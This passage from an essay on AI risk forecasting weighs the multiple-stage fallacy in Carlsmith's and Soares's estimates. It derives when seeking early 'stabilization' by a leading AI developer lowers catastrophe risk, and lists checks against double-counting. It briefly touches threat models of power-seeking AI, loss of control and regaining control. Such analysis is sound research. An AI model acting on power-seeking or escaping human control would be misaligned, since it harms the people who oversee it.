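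Carlsmith replied that some claims do need many things to be true. If someone predicts that you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, you should multiply the probabilities. He also doubted that survival strictly needed all three of Soares's conditions. He thought that when one cause affects several steps, a good argument should make that cause a premise. Silver, for instance, could have made Trump's strength as a campaigner a separate premise in his forecast. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith added that refusing to split a claim can hide how much it requires. Another commenter said that good forecasters often split questions, partly because people tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen.

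Both of them seem partly right. A leader can't stabilize anything without a lead, control, a decision and an intervention that works, so the five conditions belong in the estimate. But five even chances multiply to 3 per cent, and the middling estimate of 2.25 per cent is suspiciously close to that. The forecaster can check it by guessing *S* directly. If the guess is 10 per cent and the lead stays at 0.25, then K, A and W need to average about 74 per cent, not the 53 per cent implied by the middling numbers. The forecaster then has to decide which average is more believable. Making the size of the lead a premise, as in the example of narrow and overwhelming leads, follows Carlsmith's advice and often makes this decision easier.

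Correcting the multiple-stage fallacy changes the estimated chance of stabilization, but not how good the resulting regimes are expected to be. If *S* is 10 per cent and N is still 0.6, starting from 40 per cent still gives a total of 40 per cent.

### When trying for it lowers the risk

Trying for early stabilization can do harm even if it fails, so whether anyone should try is a different question from how much the prospect should reassure an observer. Let *c* be the risk if nobody seeks stabilization, *r* the risk if somebody seeks it and fails, *h* the risk if they succeed (including the risk of catastrophic rule), and *s* the chance that they succeed. For simplicity, we assume that stabilization never happens unless somebody seeks it.

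The risk if somebody seeks it is *sh* + (1 − *s*)*r*, which can also be written as *r* − *s*(*r* − *h*). This is below *c* only if

*r* − *c* < *s* × (*r* − *h*).

The left side is the extra risk from a failed attempt. The right side is the chance of success multiplied by how much better success is than failure. If *c* is 0.20, *r* is 0.25 and *h* is 0.10, the condition is 0.05 < 0.15*s*, so *s* must exceed one third. Other illustrative values give these results.

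| *c* | *r* | *h* | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.10 | More than 17 per cent |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | More than 33 per cent |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | More than 50 per cent |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 | More than 50 per cent |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | No chance is high enough |
| 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.40 | More than 7.5 per cent |

The favourable estimate has a 31 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent risk afterwards, so with *c* at 0.20 and *r* at 0.25 it just misses the threshold. Seeking stabilization would raise the risk from 20 to 20.4 per cent. If failure added four points of risk instead of five, seeking it would lower the risk slightly. Nobody can estimate the harm from a race to within one percentage point, so at this level of risk we can't tell whether seeking stabilization is worthwhile, even with the favourable numbers. The last row shows why people who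 expect disaster by default are much more willing to gamble.

The simplifying assumption is not quite true, because a company could get far ahead for commercial reasons and only then decide to stop everyone else. In that case, *c* should account for the chance of an unplanned stabilization, and *s* should still be the full chance of success when somebody is trying. If unplanned stabilizations usually turn out well, *c* is lower and a deliberate attempt has to do better to be worthwhile.

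### Reviewing someone else's estimate

1. Find out what the author counts as a catastrophe, and check that the starting risk and N use the same definition.
2. Check that each probability assumes the earlier conditions hold, and ask for the reason behind it.
3. Look for a cause that affects several conditions, such as the size of the lead or how hard alignment is. Work out the estimate separately for each version of that cause, then average the results.
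4. Guess the chance of a successful stabilization directly and compare it with the product. If they differ a lot, find out which condition is responsible.
5. Put the numbers into the formula for total risk, including catastrophic regimes and the extra danger from failed attempts.
6. Check whether the author has counted stabilization twice.

An author who lowers a risk estimate because a leader might stop dangerous AI may be counting that benefit twice if the starting estimate already allows for people stopping it. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth probabilities, for example, allow for the world responding to warnings and bringing the systems back under control. Suppose he would have put the fifth at 50 per cent (an invented figure) rather than 40 if he had ruled out early stabilization. His estimate would then have been 6.4 per cent, so the 5.1 per cent he reached already includes the benefit.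 Reducing it by another 20 per cent for stabilization would give 4.1 per cent, which is too low. His estimate also leaves out the risk of AI giving power to the wrong people, so anyone who lowers it to account for a successful leader has to add the risk of a bad one.

Another sign is that an author lowers the risk of each route to catastrophe because somebody would block it, and then lowers the total for the same reason. In the earlier example, five routes at 10 per cent each gave a total of 41 per cent. If there is a 30 per cent chance of a stabilization that would block them all and turn out well, the correct total is 28.7 per cent. Cutting each route to 7 per cent and then taking 30 per cent off the combined figure gives 21.3 per cent.

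The same check should show whether the author has counted an agreed halt twice by also crediting it to the leader, or counted a loss of control twice by letting it lower both L and K.
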